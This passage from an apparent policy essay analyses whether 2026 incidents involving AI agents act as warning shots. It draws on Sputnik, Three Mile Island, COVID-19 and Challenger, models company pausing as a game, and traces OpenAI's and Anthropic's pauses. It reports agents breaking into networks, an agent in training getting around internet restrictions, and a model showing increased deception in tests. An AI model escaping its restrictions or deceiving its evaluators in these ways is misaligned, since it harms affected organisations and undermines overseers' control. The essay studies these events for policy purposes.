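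Disclosure therefore affects whether an incident can be a focusing event. News of the break-in reached most officials and the public within the same few days. People learned of the message board inside OpenAI almost three months after it began, as one detail of a story they already knew.

Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that similar shocks had very different political effects, depending largely on whether organised groups were ready to use them. Earthquakes had a community of scientists and engineers with proposals to promote, while hurricanes had fewer such advocates. This supports the suggestion that an AI warning will work only if somebody has a policy ready.

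Three famous cases show how little the response depends on the number of deaths.

| | Sputnik (1957) | Three Mile Island (1979) | COVID-19 (from 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Great for the public, less so for specialists | Great for the public | Great for the public, though experts had long warned of a pandemic |
| Direct harm | None | No deaths conclusively linked to it | 15 to 35 million excess deaths |
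| Attribution | Immediate and certain | Immediate and certain | Origin still unresolved |
| Policy that followed | Far more money for science and education | Stricter nuclear regulation | Vast emergency measures, slower and weaker prevention |

Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, most Americans were vaguely aware of Soviet advances, including the hydrogen bomb and a long-range missile test that August. The satellite made those facts feel important. Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett, who headed the US Office of Naval Research, dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", but the public disagreed. Within a year Congress had passed the National Defense Education Act, and by 1959 the annual budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled. Gwern argues that people can always dismiss a harmless event. That is true of individuals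 such as Bennett, but Sputnik shows that such an event can still alarm a country. The alarm led the United States to race faster, though, and most people hoping for an AI warning want the opposite.

Three Mile Island is a better precedent for restraint. The accident had an obvious cause and an industry to blame, and it disrupted ordinary life, with more than 100,000 people leaving their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier, so many Americans already had a story that the accident fitted. But people give the accident too much credit for ending the boom in reactor construction. Utilities had already been cancelling reactors for several years, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected.

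COVID-19 was by far the deadliest of the three, and governments reacted to the emergency on an enormous scale, but they were slower to act on preventing the next pandemic. The members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025. That same month President Trump ordered restrictions on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which Soares had criticised governments for failing to ban. The pandemic's effect on policy was therefore still growing five years later, after many people had dismissed it as a failed warning.

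In these cases, clear attribution goes with a stronger preventive response than heavy loss of life does. OpenAI named itself within days of the break-in, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes the incident will matter. But three cases can't establish a rule, especially since people remember these three for their drama and much more easily forget sudden, clearly attributed events that changed nothing. Birkland's method of comparing many events of the same kind is better. Researchers could apply it to AI by listing every publicly known incident above a chosen severity and counting the hearings, bills and news stories that followed each one.

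### How to find out

The easiest test would be to ask the same 22 people the 2023 questions again. The sceptics have already said how much a case like the break-in should change their estimates. If they now find reasons why it doesn't count and leave their estimates at about 0.1%, that would support the view that people explain warnings away. If they have raised their estimates to 0.2% or higher, they are responding to evidence as they said they would, and the remaining disagreement is about how much evidence one incident provides.

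An experiment would reveal more about the public's reaction than another poll. Researchers could tell one randomly chosen group nothing about the break-in, tell a second that agents got in but left the public models unchanged, and tell a third that the agents had enough access to do serious damage. Random assignment would keep differences between people who follow AI news and people who don't from biasing the comparison. About 1,500 people in each group would give a good chance of detecting a five-point difference in the share who want AI development to slow down. If support for a slowdown were higher only in the third group, the wording of companies' first statements would matter a great deal.

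Even a large change in opinion might not lead to political action, because people can worry about AI without caring about it as much as they care about prices or healthcare. In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues asked sceptics and worriers how likely it was that at least 15% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a Gallup poll at the start of 2030. The median answer in both groups was 5%. If the share came close to 15% after a serious incident, politicians would have a reason to act that general unease has not given them.

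## Can a warning change course while companies compete?

A company can take a warning seriously and still keep going. If it stops or slows development, it loses time and revenue, while everyone, including rivals that carry on, benefits from the lower risk of a disaster. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) treats this as a public-goods problem in which each company would rather let another slow down first.

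### Two companies and one incident

Suppose companies A and B learn of the same alarming incident. Each can pause until it understands the cause, or patch the immediate fault and continue. A company that pauses loses 6 points, but its pause also gives both companies 4 points, because a disaster at either one would hurt both. The numbers are made up, but any that rank the outcomes in the same order lead to the same result.

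| | B pauses | B patches and continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A 2, B 2 | A −2, B 4 |
| A patches and continues | A 4, B −2 | A 0, B 0 |

If B pauses, A gets 2 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets −2 by pausing and 0 by continuing. A does better by continuing either way, and so does B. So both continue and get 0 each, although each would have got 2 if both had paused.

A legal duty could change this. Suppose a company that continues faces a fine of 6 points and inspectors catch it half the time, which lowers its payoff by 3 points on average. If B pauses, A now gets 2 by pausing and 1 by continuing. If B continues, A gets −2 by pausing and −3 by continuing. Pausing is now better in both cases. This holds whenever the average penalty exceeds 2 points, so if inspectors caught only 10% of violations, the fine would have to exceed 20.

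A verified joint commitment can work without a fine. Each company promises to pause for as long as independent evaluators confirm that the other has paused too. Neither can then get 4 points by continuing while the other pauses, so each chooses between 2 points if both pause and 0 if both continue. Without verification, A has to worry that B is secretly continuing.

Companies also have to agree on when to stop. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate cooperation, in which people wanted to cooperate but their contributions collapsed when they were unsure where the dangerous threshold lay. Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans in advance that state what would make them act and what they would do. A company could also post a bond and lose it if it didn't follow its plan.

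A warning can also work without any agreement if the incident convinces a company that its own models are a danger to the company itself. The table leaves out this case. If pausing were worth 7 points to A instead of 4, A would pause whatever B did.

### How a known fault becomes normal

Companies can also carry on after a warning without weighing the risk at all. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* and described what she called the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a safety standard, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions they stop seeing the departure as a problem.

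NASA's engineers had known for years that the O-rings, seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, were eroding in flight. Each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. The night before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that the seals might fail in the cold. Originally, someone had to prove that a launch was safe, but by then anyone who wanted to stop one had to prove it was unsafe. NASA managers challenged the warning, and Morton Thiokol's own managers then overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts. Vaughan found that the people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe.

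*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers are vulnerable to the same process. It identifies four mechanisms behind the process, and the events at OpenAI in the summer offer some support for each.

| Mechanism | At AI developers generally | At OpenAI before the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | Safety tests can delay a release | Executives reportedly said testing had to move quickly so that models could ship on time |
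| False assurance from past success | A release without an accident seems to prove that the tests work | Responders let the run continue on June 27, when agents had done no obvious damage |
| Structural secrecy | Safety findings don't reach the people who decide | Leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board |
| Weak independent oversight | Companies write and enforce their own safety policies | No outside body had to approve restarting the tests |

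OpenAI's decision to resume its evaluations by July 8 only partly resembles *Challenger*. NASA's managers knew about the erosion and had come to accept it, whereas the OpenAI leaders who dealt with the July outage thought they had fixed a security fault. Structural secrecy explains that decision better than normalisation does. The June 27 decision is closer to NASA's because the responders knew what the agents were doing, but it was a single decision rather than a gradual drift.

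An earlier case at OpenAI shows how hard it is to identify such a drift as it happens. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI added tests and monitoring, then restored limited access. The response could be sensible learning or the start of a habit of patching and continuing.

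Barkett and colleagues admit that full evidence of normalisation usually appears only after the disaster, but they suggest a partial test. They would expect a company that is learning to change its safety policies in response to new information about danger, and one that is normalising the danger to loosen them in response to what its competitors do.

### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code, or using tools that could reach the internet, in its research clusters. It restored more limited access fairly quickly. On August 7 it announced that it was slowing the release of a new model, Astra (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

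OpenAI said on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

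The break-in wasn't the only reason OpenAI acted. Astra was not involved in it, and the Preparedness Framework had already committed OpenAI to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent.

By September 4, four weeks after slowing the release, OpenAI had unveiled the model as GPT-6 Astra, its first to reach the Critical threshold. Demand strained OpenAI's computers so much that the company paused new subscriptions to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

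The second pause followed another escape. On September 20 an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the company also abandoned the model involved. Training resumed on October 1 with no internet access for frontier models. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

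OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had shown more deception in tests than its predecessor, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026).

### Costly changes and ordinary repairs

A change shows that a warning outweighed competitive pressure only if the company gave up something it wanted to keep, such as time or a product. Many of OpenAI's changes would make sense even for a company still competing as hard as it could.

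| Change | Main cost | Compatible with racing? |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger sandboxes, no live internet in frontier training | Engineering work, fewer kinds of training task | Yes |
| Wider monitoring | About 20% extra on the computing it monitors | Mostly |
| Pausing if staff can't dismiss a severe alert in 30 minutes | Interrupted runs | Yes, if alerts are rare |
| August pause | Two weeks of training on upcoming models | Only if short |
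| Largest run on hold | Unknown, since OpenAI gave no restart date in August | No, if it lasted months |
| Pause from September 20 to October 1 | 11 days of work with the strongest models, and one abandoned model | Only if short |
| No release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned product | No |

The cancelled release is the best evidence of restraint, since OpenAI gave up something it could have sold. The hold on the largest run might be better evidence, but outsiders would need to know how long it lasted and what OpenAI had originally planned. The two pauses totaled about 25 days and covered different work. That is a significant delay when leading companies are often only a few months apart, but OpenAI was still able to compete. By December the UK's AI Security Institute was publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

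The 30-minute rule is a small change, but it reverses the burden of proof that failed at NASA, because staff now have to show that an alert is false to keep a run going. It worked poorly in September. The run failed to stop automatically, staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and someone halted it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. That was five times the limit, if the alert was severe enough for the rule to apply. It was still an improvement on June, when OpenAI's responders did not stop the run at all.

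OpenAI's behaviour doesn't fit the simple table, in which neither company pauses alone. Four days before the August announcement, Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, so OpenAI wasn't matching its closest rival. OpenAI may have had unusually strong reasons of its own to pause. Agents had attacked its network, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. He also thought the effort's length would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

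OpenAI's actions in the autumn look more like learning than normalisation by Barkett and colleagues' test, because the pauses followed test results and an incident. OpenAI is still rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and the new version will be important evidence. If it drops the promise to pause at the Critical level shortly after a Critical model sold very well, normalisation would become the better explanation.

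### Promises that weaken under pressure

Companies were already loosening their commitments before the break-in. KQED reported in July that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades leading AI companies on safety, had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if they approached certain danger levels. Competition can also enter a safety policy directly. Mengesha cites Anthropic's proposals, which allow it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes the same capability threshold without them. This is understandable, since holding back alone might achieve little. But if every company adopts such a clause, they could all lower their safeguards to match the least careful one.

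In the years before the 2026 pauses, OpenAI significantly sped up its vetting of new models as competition intensified, according to Shepparton News. Faster testing leaves less time to investigate a strange result, though it isn't necessarily worse, because companies can automate much of it.

Some companies also kept releasing models while others slowed down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. In that period, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close.

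Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, so investors did not obviously punish the company. One morning's trading proves little, but it is a reason to doubt that financial markets always force a company to hurry.

### Proposals to slow down together

On September 4 the state legislators behind the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois asked companies to negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, which independent third parties would verify. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), from Scott Wiener's office, they call the agents' behaviour a warning shot. They don't want the pact to replace legislation. In the table's terms, they are asking for the verified joint commitment first and the legal duty later. They are starting with companies because they think AI is probably advancing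 faster than governments can act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

Within days, company leaders also began to discuss slowing down. Siddiqui reported on September 11 that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff about the possibility of coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Amodei then published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argues for slower progress because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because the agents at Hugging Face showed a kind of misalignment that could be catastrophic in more capable agents. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

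Amodei had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. With today's models, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. The essay proposes evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then agreements with other governments. Evaluators come first because they would let companies check one another's promises.

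Some of that coordination would need government help because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back products, even if they have good motives. Altman agreed with the call to slow down and said OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators, while Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan.

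At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation. Developers would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, let outsiders test the models, and accept embedded evaluators. The government could block models it found unsafe. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which doesn't apply to safety research.

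Amodei still rejects a full pause, arguing that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are too great to give up and that it can be built safely. He also thinks competition can improve safety. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies soon take an interest in them. In the table, this would raise the private reward for caution. thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that staying there also pushes others to race.

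### Too little, or a gift to the leaders

Some critics think Amodei asks for far too little. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes there might be six more generations of Claude once AI can improve itself. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, although the real delay would be shorter because companies could continue research with older models. The legal proposal is therefore much more serious than what Anthropic has done alone.

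In August David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, attacked an idea for an industry regulator that would test and approve models before release, and said Amodei was behind it. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes Sacks predicting that models would wait in line for tests, approval might eventually take years, and China would win. He also expects "pure regulatory capture", in which regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit.

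The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that strict rules would protect the companies already in the lead, because Anthropic can afford expensive compliance work and a new company can't. The article also questions the independence of METR, which gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. An Open Philanthropy co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR has nevertheless published unflattering findings about Anthropic's monitoring. The article's other example is more worrying. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator, which gives Accenture a strong reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

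Anthropic's self-interest doesn't show that its proposals are bad. In the table, a law that makes both companies pause leaves each with 2 points instead of 0, so a selfish company and a public-spirited one could both lobby for it. The design of the rules is better evidence of capture than self-interest is. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier mostly restricts the leaders, because a start-up that is catching up wouldn't have such a model. A long approval queue for every new model would protect the leaders far more. Sacks's warning about queues is therefore a good argument against that kind of rule, but a weak argument against rules in general.

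The point about China is harder to answer, because an American law would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. If each wait of 60 to 90 days delayed American companies by its full length and Chinese companies didn't slow down, two to six waits would use up that lead. Amodei wants to protect it by restricting exports of advanced chips and preventing the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The White House has also set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, but reporting an accident is much easier than proving that nobody is secretly training a model.

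### Anthropic's decision in January

Researchers could check how much competition shapes safety decisions by comparing the dates of policy changes, incidents and rival releases. If companies mostly loosen their rules or end their pauses soon after a competitor launches something better, competition is outweighing warnings. If the changes follow test results and incidents instead, companies are responding to danger. Barkett and colleagues point out that many of these policies have public revision histories, so researchers could begin now. Embedded evaluators would have to provide the dates of internal pauses.

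Anthropic's delayed training run offers an earlier test. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work by January. Outsiders will learn little about the effect of competition unless the work is unfinished by then, in which case Anthropic will have to choose between waiting longer while Google and OpenAI move ahead and starting with its own conditions unmet. The result would be much more informative if Anthropic published those conditions before January, because the METR staff working inside the company could then report whether it had met them.
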